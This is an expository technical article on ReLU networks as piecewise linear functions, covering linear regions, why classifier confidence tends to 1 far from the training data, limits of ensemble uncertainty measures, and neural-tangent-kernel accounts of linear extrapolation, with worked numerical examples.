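# Piecewise-linear ReLU networks: their predictions and uncertainty away from the data

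## How a ReLU network becomes piecewise linear

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose units compute max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Every such network computes a piecewise linear function. Its input space is divided into finitely many regions, and within each region the output is an affine function of the input, that is, a linear function plus a constant. If an input moves away from the training examples in a straight line, the prediction changes at a constant rate once the input has crossed the last boundary between regions on its path.

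A neural network takes a list of numbers, the input, and returns one or more numbers, the output. For example, the input might be the floor area and age of a house, and the output its price. One or more hidden layers of units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function, here ReLU, to the sum. The output layer usually has no activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples. The weights and biases are then fixed, so the network is an ordinary function f. The graph of f is called its response surface, which is a curve when there is one input and a surface over a plane when there are two.

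The training examples cover only part of the response surface. Prediction between them is interpolation, and prediction outside the range or directions they cover is extrapolation. If the training houses measured 50 to 200 square metres, a price for 120 square metres is an interpolation and a price for 900 is an extrapolation. A single network returns both prices in the same form, so its output doesn't show which one the data support. A common remedy is to compare predictions from several networks trained on the same data, or from several settings of the weights drawn from a probability distribution. The standard deviation of these predictions, called the spread, is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data rather than from noise in the outcome. How the spread behaves far from the data depends on the shape of each response surface there.

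### A network with three units

Take one input, one hidden layer of three units, and the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 1.5 ReLU(x − 2).

The first unit switches on at 0, the second at 1 and the third at 2. Between those points no unit changes state, and f is the sum of whichever terms are on.

| Inputs | Units that are on | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | first | x | 1 |
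| 1 to 2 | first and second | 2 − x | −1 |
| above 2 | all three | 0.5(x − 2) | 0.5 |

The function f(x) is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and then rises forever with slope 1/2. It has kinks, or sudden changes of slope, only at 0, 1 and 2. So f(10) = 4 and f(1000) = 499.

If all the training examples lie between 0 and 2, the third unit is off for every one of them, so its output weight of 1.5 does not affect the fit. A second network with a weight of 3 instead makes identical predictions up to x = 2 and then climbs with slope 2, reaching 16 at x = 10, where the first network gives 4. The spread of the pair, which is half the difference between their predictions, is zero on the data, 6 at x = 10 and 13.5 at x = 20. The piecewise-linear form alone does not determine whether training produces pairs like this one.

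### From switches to matrices

The same bookkeeping works for any number of inputs, units and layers. The derivation below follows Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, with lighter notation. Write the input as a column vector x with d entries. Hidden layer l has a weight matrix W_l and a bias vector b_l, and with two hidden layers the network is

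f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Now fix one particular x. Each unit is either on or off there. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of the first layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. Multiplying by D₁ keeps the positive entries and deletes the rest, which is exactly what ReLU does at this x. So

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

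Only matrix products and sums remain, and multiplying them out gives f(x) = Vx + a, with

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

Adding layers only makes the products longer. In the three-unit network, all units are on when x > 2, so D₁ is the identity matrix, V = 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 and a = 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, which matches 0.5(x − 2).

The matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on x, so the formula holds only as long as no unit switches. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b is on where w·x + b > 0 and off elsewhere. Either condition confines x to a half-space, which is one side of a hyperplane (a point on a line, a line in a plane, a plane in space). With the first-layer pattern fixed, the input to a second-layer unit's ReLU is also an affine function of x, so that unit's condition is again a half-space. The same argument applies to each later layer. For a given on/off pattern, a network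 with N hidden units therefore yields N half-spaces, and their intersection is the set of inputs that share the pattern, called a linear region. The region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, because each half-space is convex.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, described the units' switching boundaries as an arrangement of bent hyperplanes. A deeper unit's boundary is straight inside each region made by the earlier layers and can bend only where it crosses a boundary between those regions.

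The literature uses "linear region" in several senses, and only some of them guarantee that the regions are convex. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions that are not equivalent. One of their examples has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units and no biases. Where y > x > 0, the first two units of each layer are on, and multiplying the matrices gives f = −x. The whole function is max(−y, min(0, −x)), which uses the three formulas 0, −x and −y. But the network has seven on/off patterns, two of which occur only along half-lines, so only five cover any area. Three of those five share the formula −y, and their union has an inward corner, so it is not convex. Counting formulas therefore gives three regions, while counting patterns gives seven, or five if regions must have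 area. The next argument relies on convexity, so it needs the definition with one region per pattern. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for typical weights the two ways of counting give very similar numbers.

### Why every ray ends in one region

Hein and colleagues proved that, for any nonzero input x, the points αx all lie in a single linear region once α is large enough.

The proof relies on there being finitely many regions, since N units allow at most 2^N patterns, and on every region being convex. If a convex region contains two points of the ray, it contains the stretch between them, so each region meets the ray in one unbroken stretch or not at all. Finitely many stretches therefore cover the infinite ray, so at least one of them must be infinitely long and include every αx beyond some value α₀. Hein and colleagues argued by contradiction instead, because a ray that changed region endlessly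 would have to re-enter a region it had left, which convexity rules out.

Nothing in the argument requires the ray to start at zero. From any starting point x₀ and in any direction v, the points x₀ + αv finally stay in one unbounded region, an outer region, and there

f(x₀ + αv) = (Vx₀ + a) + α(Vv).

This is a straight line in α with slope Vv. The slope may be zero, as it is to the left of 0 in the three-unit network. In a classifier, these lines are the logits, the raw scores of the classes. When one logit grows faster than the others, the gap between them widens and the softmax function gives that class a confidence near 1.

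Counting kinks also leads to the same conclusion. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of straight pieces along any line segment by the product (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), where n_l is the number of units in layer l. Along a stretch where the earlier layers are affine, each unit can cross zero at most once, so n units cut the stretch into at most n + 1 pieces. The bound does not depend on the segment's length, so it holds for the entire ray, which therefore has finitely many kinks and a last one. Three layers of 32 units allow at most 33³ = 35,937 pieces.

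Neither argument establishes where the last kink along a ray lies relative to the data. Depending on the weights, it can be at the edge of the training examples or a thousand times further out. Although the output eventually follows a straight line along each ray, the distant surface need not be a single plane, because rays in neighbouring directions can end in different outer regions with different slopes. Both arguments hold for any weights, trained or random, so neither establishes whether the final slope is sensible.

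### How many regions there are

The ceiling of 2^N, which Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, stated for any network of N rectifier units, is far too generous for a shallow network. With one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, the regions are the cells into which m hyperplanes cut the input space, and their number is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

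where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. Three units and one input give 1 + 3 = 4, the four rows of the table above.

Adding layers can greatly increase the number of linear regions. Montúfar and colleagues combined the units of a layer with alternating signs, so that their sum zigzags between 0 and 1 and maps p neighbouring intervals to the same interval. Each kink added by the next layer then appears p times in the input. Repeating this construction multiplies the number of regions at each layer. By their formula, a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units has at least 34.7 million regions for some setting of the weights, while a single layer with the same 96 units has at most 4,657.

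Such settings are fragile. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the example of a sawtooth with 2^n teeth that needs only 3n + 4 units. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroyed most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never lowers the number of linear regions, so such settings have a positive probability, though perhaps a tiny one. The two observations are compatible because noise of 0.1 is too large a change for that guarantee to apply.

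Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random weights, as before training, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, N, regardless of depth. A unit adds many kinks only if the input to its ReLU crosses zero many times, which does not happen with weights of ordinary size. In d dimensions, their estimate for the average number of regions is N^d/d!, the same as for a shallow network. The proof assumes bounded gradients and biases that do not cluster tightly. Training could in principle break both conditions, so they also counted regions during training on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the count started close to the number of units, dipped early in training, then recovered, staying fairly close to its initial value throughout. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*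 (2023) reports that in some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the shallow networks had slightly more regions than the deep ones.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, enumerated every region of small networks trained to separate three clusters of points. Networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions. The construction of Montúfar and colleagues reaches roughly 99 billion for that architecture, while a single layer of 64 units has at most 8.3 million. The trained deep networks therefore had fewer regions than a single-layer network with the same number of units can have, as the average-case theory would suggest.

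Harder tasks do not reliably make a network form more linear regions. Qi and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units on random points with random labels, and counted the regions inside a square around the data. Before training there were about 1,151. At the last checkpoint there were 2,436 with 200 points, 4,229 with 500, 1,925 with 2,000 and only 41 with 10,000. The count rises before it falls, although they describe the result as a loss of regions with growing complexity. At 10,000 points the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary, a failure Hanin and Rolnick had already seen when they gave a network of this size too much to memorise. The count also depends on the optimiser. With 5,000 points, after 10,000 passes through the data, the usual optimiser (Adam) left 452 regions and plain stochastic gradient descent left 962, not far below the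 starting value. The collapse looks more like a training failure than a property of ReLU networks.

Training also falls short when the target is piecewise linear. In another test, Qi and colleagues fitted three-layer networks to one-dimensional targets with a known number of pieces. For a target with four pieces, their bound requires two units, but the smallest network that fitted reliably had 108. For targets with 24 or 32 pieces, no network succeeded, even with 192 units.

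The training objective also changes the number of linear regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted regions on a plane through three images. A classifier trained on MNIST labels had 12,817 regions, while the same encoder trained by SimSiam, a method that learns from altered copies of an image without labels, had 3,653. On a harder set of clothing images, the classifier had 78,178. Raw counts can exaggerate how strongly a surface bends, because many neighbouring regions have nearly the same affine function. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites this finding from earlier work on trained networks.

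For predictions away from the data, the number of unbounded regions matters more than the total number of regions. A single layer of 96 units with two inputs divides the plane with 96 lines. A very large circle crosses each line twice, so at most 192 of the 4,657 regions are unbounded. With more inputs, the unbounded share can be much larger. If a single hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs, and its hyperplanes are in general position, every region is unbounded. An unbounded region can therefore contain training data. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing data were unbounded more often than regions overall in their two image-classification tasks, but less often in a regression on Californian house prices. For the image tasks they examined only the last layers, on a compressed version of the input, so the pattern may not carry over to whole networks. Where it does, the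 network's linear extrapolation starts among the data rather than at some distance from them.

Finding all the regions of a large network is infeasible in practice. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region, that is, whether it bends anywhere, is NP-hard.

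### Which components keep the form

The derivation used only the facts that each layer is affine and each activation function is affine on finitely many intervals. Many common components share these properties. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses the rule that a composition of piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear, and Hein and colleagues listed what the rule covers.

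- Convolution, which slides one small set of weights across an image, is a matrix multiplication with repeated entries.
- Residual and skip connections add an earlier layer's values to a later one's. On a region where both are affine, so is the sum.
- Average pooling replaces a patch of values by their mean, which is linear.
- Max pooling keeps the largest value of a patch. The pattern must then also record which value won, and each such record adds further half-spaces.
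- Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of deleting them, so the diagonal matrices hold that constant where they held 0.

The ray lemma still holds for all of these, because the regions are still finite in number and convex. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the regions are convex for every piecewise linear activation function.

Some other components are not piecewise affine. GELU, an activation function common in language models, multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The result is a smooth curve that is close to ReLU for large positive or negative t but not exactly affine on any interval. Softmax attention computes products of the input with itself, passes them through exponentials and uses the results to weight the input, so no choice of zones makes it affine. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values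 and divides by their standard deviation. Because that divisor changes with the input, multiplying all the values by ten hardly changes the result, whereas a sloped line would keep rising. Gaines and Bi noted that their theorems have no immediate implications for activation functions that are not piecewise linear.

The exact results do not cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as a whole, because transformers combine attention with layer normalisation and often use GELU or a similar curved activation function. A feed-forward block that uses ReLU is piecewise linear in its inputs, but those inputs have already passed through attention and normalisation, so a straight ray in the original input is no longer straight when it reaches the block.

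## Proofs for any fixed network: confidence far from the data

A ReLU classifier returns one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the K logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It ranges from 1/K, when all the logits are equal, up to 1. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g = f₁ − f₂ is the gap, so the network needs only the single output g.

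The three-unit network from the previous section can serve as such a gap. Its output is 4 at x = 10, which gives a confidence of 0.982, and 10 at x = 22, which gives 0.99995. Between 0 and 2, where the training examples lie, the gap never exceeds 1 and the confidence never exceeds 0.731, so the classifier is more confident at x = 22 than at any training example. For all x below 0, the gap is zero and the confidence stays at 0.5.

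### Why one class takes all the probability

Within a linear region the logits are Vx + a, so row k of V, written v_k, holds the slopes of logit k. Hein and colleagues proved that the behavior on the right-hand side of the example is typical. If no linear region has a matrix V with two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α grows. Any exceptions form a set of zero volume, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero.

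By the ray lemma, αx stays in one region once α is large enough, and there logit k equals α(v_k·x) + a_k. Let m be the class with the largest v_k·x. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_m) gives

p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(v_m − v_k)·x + a_k − a_m)),

where the sum runs over the other classes k. If m is the only class with the largest value, (v_m − v_k)·x is positive for every k. Each exponent then falls in a straight line towards minus infinity, and p_m tends to 1. If another class k ties with m, then (v_m − v_k)·x = 0. Since the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are only finitely many pairs of classes and finitely many regions, so all the ties together have zero volume too.

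The gap grows linearly, so the probability of the losing classes shrinks exponentially. In the example, the odds of the other class fall by a factor of e, about 2.7, with every two further units of x.

The exceptions are rays that run alongside a decision boundary, where two classes are equally probable. With two classes and a gap of w·x + c in some outer region, the confidence is below 99.9% only where |w·x + c| < 6.9. These points form a strip of width 13.8/|w| around the boundary. The strip doesn't widen with distance, so it covers a shrinking share of directions.

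The condition on the rows is stricter than the proof requires, since identical rows are a problem only when they tie for the largest slope. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine such a failure in a normally trained network unless its output was constant. The output is constant on the left side of the example, where every unit is off and both rows are zero, so the confidence doesn't change.

A trained image classifier can end up in the same state. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from 100 photographs of other classes and moved away from each in a random direction. The standard network approached maximal confidence, and so did even networks trained to be unsure about unrelated images. One ReLU network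 without any built-in safeguard did not. Its training method, GOOD, minimises an upper bound on the confidence around unrelated images, and all units of its last hidden layer were off in every distant region they examined. They had no guarantee that this happens in all directions, and nobody has shown how to enforce it everywhere in an ordinary ReLU classifier.

### Why rescaling the logits does not help

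Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. But this only divides V and a by T, which gives another ReLU network with the same regions. The rows of V still differ wherever they did before, so the theorem still applies. With T = 10, the confidence in the example drops from 0.982 to 0.599 at x = 10, but it returns to 0.982 at x = 82 and reaches 0.99995 at x = 202.

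With two classes, changing the temperature can't change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence rises with the size of the gap at every T. Hein and colleagues noted that a reject option, under which the classifier gives no prediction when its confidence is below a threshold, fails as well. Far enough out, the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1.

High confidence also makes it hard to tell how far away an input is. The derivative of the winning probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 1. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels instead of one, inputs at distances d and 10d from the decision boundary therefore receive practically the same score. In the example, double-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly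 1 from x = 76 onwards, although the gap keeps growing.

### Classifiers whose confidence falls with distance

High confidence far from the data is not a property of softmax alone. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite limit for radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points x_l. Their logits are

f_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

with one term for each training point. Far from all of them every term is close to zero, all the logits are nearly equal, and each class has a probability near 1/K.

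The theorem includes a distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let C be the largest value, over all pairs of classes j and k, of Σ |c_kl − c_jl|. Two logits can then differ by at most C exp(−γr²). It follows that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(C / ln(1 + Kε)).

For two classes with γ = 1 and C = 10, both probabilities are within 0.01 of one half once the input is 2.5 units from the nearest training point.

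Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, supplied one by adding two density models to the ReLU classifier. One describes the training inputs and the other describes unrelated inputs, and each is a sum of Gaussian bells. If s_k is the softmax probability of class k, and q is the estimated probability that the input belongs to the training distribution, the combined classifier returns

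p_k = q s_k + (1 − q)/K.

The theorem requires every bell of the second model to be wider than every bell of the first. Far from the data, the training density is then negligible compared with the second model's density, so q tends to 0 and p_k tends to 1/K, whatever the softmax output is. Suppose there are two classes and each model has a single bell centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and equal prior weight. At x = 4, q is 0.005, so even a softmax probability of 1 gives a p_k of only 0.502.

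Meinke and colleagues replaced the densities with a second ReLU network h and set q = 1/(1 + exp(−h)). The output-layer weights of h are all negative. The last hidden layer cannot produce negative values, so in an outer region each of its units either grows along the ray or stays constant. If at least one grows, h falls linearly to minus infinity and q tends to 0. This proof uses the same ray lemma as the proof of overconfidence, but here the negative weights fix the sign of the slope in advance. There could be directions in which no unit grows. Meinke and colleagues searched for them by gradient ascent, and q still decayed to zero in all 100 directions the search returned.

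### One extreme feature, several networks

An input may be far from the data in only one feature, like a hospital record with one extreme laboratory value. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, therefore multiplied a single feature d by a growing factor and held the others fixed. The input again ends up in one outer region, where the slopes of the logits along its path are proportional to the entries in column d of V. If V has no zero entries and the entries in column d are all different, one class's probability tends to 1.

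Their main theorem covers averages of several networks, which may be separately trained or drawn from a distribution over weights. It concerns four common measures of uncertainty:

- The maximum probability is the highest class probability in the averaged prediction.
- Class variance is the variance of a class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, −Σ p_k ln p_k.
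- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks. It is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

Entropy is zero when all the probability falls on one class and reaches its maximum, ln K, for the uniform distribution. Ulmer and Cinà mistakenly describe it as largest in the first case, but this does not affect their proof.

The theorem assumes that, in the outer region where the input ends up, every network's matrix V has no zero entries. Each logit then goes to plus or minus infinity. Ulmer and Cinà argued that the softmax saturates, so its gradient with respect to the input vanishes, and the gradients of all four measures vanish with it. They concluded that each measure settles at a fixed value.

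That conclusion is correct, even without the condition on zeros. Along the ray, every logit is a straight line in α. In the limit, all the probability goes to the classes with the largest slope, in proportions set by their constants. Each network's probabilities therefore converge, and so do the four measures, which are continuous functions of those probabilities.

However, the condition is too weak for the claim about gradients. Let the rows of V be (1, 1) and (1, 2), with no constants. As the first feature grows, the gap between the two logits stays equal to the second feature. The confidence is therefore constant along the ray, but a small change in the second feature alters it at any distance. The decision boundary runs parallel to the scaled axis. Ulmer and Cinà discussed such boundaries as the exception to their theorem and attributed them to zero entries in V, but equal entries in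 a column are enough.

The exception appeared in their experiments on two interlocking crescents of points. A single network had wide, open-ended areas of constant confidence, separated by bands along the decision boundaries where the gradient stayed high. A boundary at an angle to the axes is less of a problem for the theorem, because an input that moves along an axis eventually leaves the band. About 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero entry, and all of these lay in a single outer region.

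The meaning of the fixed value depends on whether the networks agree. Versions of the three-unit network that differ only in the third unit's output weight fit the training data equally well. Weights of 1.5, 3 and 0 give slopes of 0.5, 2 and −1 beyond x = 2. The table compares two pairs of these networks, with entropy and mutual information in nats.

| Measure | Weights 1.5 and 3, x = 10 | Limit | Weights 1.5 and 0, x = 10 | Limit |
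|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of class 1 | 0.991 | 1 | 0.491 | 0.5 |
| Class variance | 0.00008 | 0 | 0.241 | 0.25 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.051 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.006 | 0 | 0.646 | 0.693 |

In the first pair, the two networks' gaps differ by 12 at x = 10 and by 30 at x = 22, yet all four measures move towards complete certainty. Softmax hides the growing difference because both networks predict the same class. In the second pair, the networks predict different classes, so the maximum probability approaches one half, its lowest possible value for two classes, and the other three measures approach their highest values.

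Far from the data, an average of many networks becomes a vote. If four in five favour class 1, the averaged confidence settles at 0.8, the class variance at 0.16 and the mutual information at 0.50. The variance and mutual information may be well above their levels on the training data, in which case they would correctly flag the distant input. Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs therefore also requires the networks to mostly agree far away. They acknowledged that the link between the final uncertainty level and the diversity of the networks remained to be explored. In their plots, an ensemble designed to keep its members diverse had smaller areas of uniform certainty than an ordinary one. For Bayesian networks with two classes, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) describes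 a limiting confidence that is below 1 but not necessarily one half.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorem gives a limit, but not the distance at which confidence reaches a given level. Two-class confidence reaches 99.9% when the gap is 6.9, which happens at x = 15.8 in the example. The theorem would still hold if the final slope were 0.0005 instead of 0.5, but confidence would not reach 99.9% until about x = 13,800.

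Hein and colleagues measured the distance for image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their training method, which penalises confidence on noise, raised the MNIST median to 3 × 10¹⁵. The limit still held for that network, but at a scale no real input would reach.

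The proofs also require an unbounded input space. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a scaled-up image soon falls outside the valid range, and Hein and colleagues noted that their theorem does not directly apply to images. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, normally trained networks still had more than 95% confidence in at least 98.7% of cases. The clipped images are still extreme. For example, multiplying uniform noise by 28 and clipping it sets about 96% of the values to the maximum, which makes the picture nearly white.

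In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) objected that checking the pixel range would easily catch an image whose pixel values had been scaled up. They used "far" to mean unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values. The limiting result does not cover these images, but softmax confidence separates many of them from familiar ones moderately well. Ulmer and Cinà pointed out a similar restriction for tabular data, where a categorical feature such as blood group cannot grow without bound.

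The proofs also don't establish that the confident answer is wrong. For some tasks, it is debatable whether a classifier should have low confidence far from the data, which Hein and colleagues regarded as a minimal requirement for any classifier. If a classifier sorts houses into cheap and expensive by floor area, for example, high confidence that a house of 900 square metres is expensive would be justified even if the largest house in the training data measured 200. The theorem depends only on the slopes, so it holds whether or not the extrapolation is sensible.

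Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The limit along a ray does carry over. Suppose the input to a GELU unit approaches a straight line in α. If the line rises, the unit's output approaches the same line. If it falls, the output approaches zero, and if it is flat, the output approaches a constant. Weighted sums of these outputs also approach straight lines, so the same reasoning applies to each layer up to the logits. When one logit has the largest slope, the probability of its class approaches 1, as in a ReLU network.

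Measurements on a regression task fit this argument. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 GELU units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. The network's output grew on both sides, although a single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side. This is because the network had both units with positive input weights, which determine its output far to the right, and units with negative ones, which determine it far to the left. Its slopes far out were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining one, every input weight was positive after training, so its output levelled off on the left.

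## Theory and tests of trained networks: the straight line beyond the data

The ray lemma shows that every ReLU network is eventually linear along a ray, but not where the last kink lies. Trained networks usually straighten out close to the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that predictions became almost linear as soon as the input left the training range. They stressed that the finite number of regions does not imply this immediate linearity. As Rocha and colleagues point out, the region argument describes what an architecture can represent, not what gradient descent converges to.

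The data alone cannot determine how a prediction continues beyond them. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) notes that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree to any tolerance inside the window and disagree arbitrarily outside it. In one of its examples, the ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine function differs from the sine by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the polynomial is 11.9 and the sine is 0. Which continuation a network produces depends on its architecture and training, so showing that its predictions become linear immediately outside the data requires a theory of training.

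### The neural tangent kernel

Gradient descent reduces a network's errors by making small changes to all its weights and biases, written together as θ. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the prediction at x with respect to θ. With squared loss, a step of size η on the example (x_i, y_i) changes θ by −η(f(x_i) − y_i)∇f(x_i). To first order, the prediction at any other input x then changes by

−η (f(x_i) − y_i) K(x, x_i), where K(x, x_i) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x_i).

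The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how strongly a correction at x_i carries over to x. In an ordinary network K changes during training, because the gradients depend on the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that it stays constant in an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random starting weights and infinitesimally small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, and the prediction after convergence is

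f(x) = (K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_n)) K_train⁻¹ Y.

Here K_train is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and Y is the column of their labels. The prediction f(x) is a weighted sum of the kernel values K(x, x_i), with weights chosen so that f fits every training example. The formula assumes that the network outputs zero everywhere before training; otherwise, its random initial function adds another term.

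For a "two-layer" ReLU network, which has one hidden layer and an output layer, the kernel has a closed form. Write x̂ = (x, 1) for the input with a constant 1 appended to carry the bias, and let φ be the angle between x̂ and x̂′. Up to a constant factor, which cancels in the prediction,

K(x, x′) = |x̂||x̂′| (sin φ + 2(π − φ) cos φ).

Take three training examples, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which fit both x² and |x|. The formula gives the kernel values weights of 0.239, −0.435 and 0.239, and the resulting function has these slopes to the right of the data:

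| Input | Slope of the trained prediction |
|---|---|
| just above 1 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.794 |
| limit | 0.795 |

An infinitely wide network has infinitely many kinks, so the slope never becomes exactly constant, but it is within 6% of its limit from the edge of the data onwards. At x = 10 the prediction is 8.1, compared with 100 for x² and 10 for |x|.

### How fast the slope settles

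The first theorem of Xu and colleagues covers two-layer ReLU networks that follow the kernel formula. For any direction v and point x₀ = tv, f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) approaches β_v h as t grows, for every h > 0, where β_v is a constant. The difference between the slope and β_v shrinks at the rate O(1/t).

The proof treats the trained network as an average over infinitely many hidden units. Each has a random weight vector w and is on where w·x̂ ≥ 0, which gives

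f(x) = ∫ (b_w·x̂ + c_w w·x̂) dP(w), taken over the units that are on at x.

The coefficients b_w and c_w depend only on the training data. Far along the ray, x̂ = (tv, 1) points in almost the same direction as (v, 0). If v has length 1, the angle between them is arctan(1/t). A unit has yet to switch only if its boundary falls within that angle. The share of such units is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. The other units have reached their final state and contribute a constant slope. The units that switch between t and t + h make up a share of order h/(t(t + h)), and each adds at most a term of order t/h to the measured slope. Their total effect is therefore of order 1/(t + h), which goes to zero as t grows.

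The limiting slope is the same average with v in place of x:

β_v = ∫ (b_w·(v, 0) + c_w w·(v, 0)) dP(w), over the units with w·(v, 0) ≥ 0.

The slope beyond the data depends on the direction and on all the training inputs and labels, and it need not match the target's slope at the edge of the data. In the example, the fitted function has a slope of 1.23 just inside x = 1 and 0.75 just outside. For an ordinary ReLU network and dense data, Rocha and colleagues approximate the slope beyond the data by the slope at the edge. A network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 would then continue roughly as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36.

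The theorem goes further than the ray lemma by giving a rate. But the constant in O(1/t) depends on the training data, and t measures distance from the origin, not from the edge of the data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the straight part begins at the edge, though experiments give evidence that it does.

The role of the origin becomes visible when the data lie far from it. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, moved the whole training set towards infinity in one direction and found that, near the origin, the infinitely wide network converges to a quadratic function rather than a linear one. In this limit the training inputs become indistinguishable under the kernel, so K_train has no inverse and the proof needs a small regularising term. Kim considers the result compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which concerns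 test points far from the origin. In Kim's setting, a network of finite width would still be piecewise linear, with many small kinks approximating the curve. The common practice of centring the inputs before training avoids this situation.

### When a linear target comes out right

If the target is linear, a straight continuation can be correct. Xu and colleagues proved that 2d training examples, consisting of d mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites, are enough for the network to recover a target β·x with d inputs exactly, at any distance. They also proved that if the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, the prediction at every x converges in probability to β·x as the number of examples grows. A cube around the origin satisfies this condition, as does the surface of a sphere. Both results assume the kernel regime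 and a network without biases.

A network with one input dimension shows why missing directions matter. Without a bias, each hidden unit is on either for all positive inputs or for all negative ones, so the function has one slope to the right of zero and another to the left. The kernel between a positive and a negative input is zero. A network trained on y = 2x only at positive inputs learns the right-hand slope correctly, but it predicts 0 at x = −5, where the target is −10. Adding a single negative example corrects this error. Ordinary linear regression doesn't need that example, because a linear model has only one slope to estimate. With more input dimensions, each direction has its own mixture of active units, and examples from one part of the space only partly determine the slopes elsewhere.

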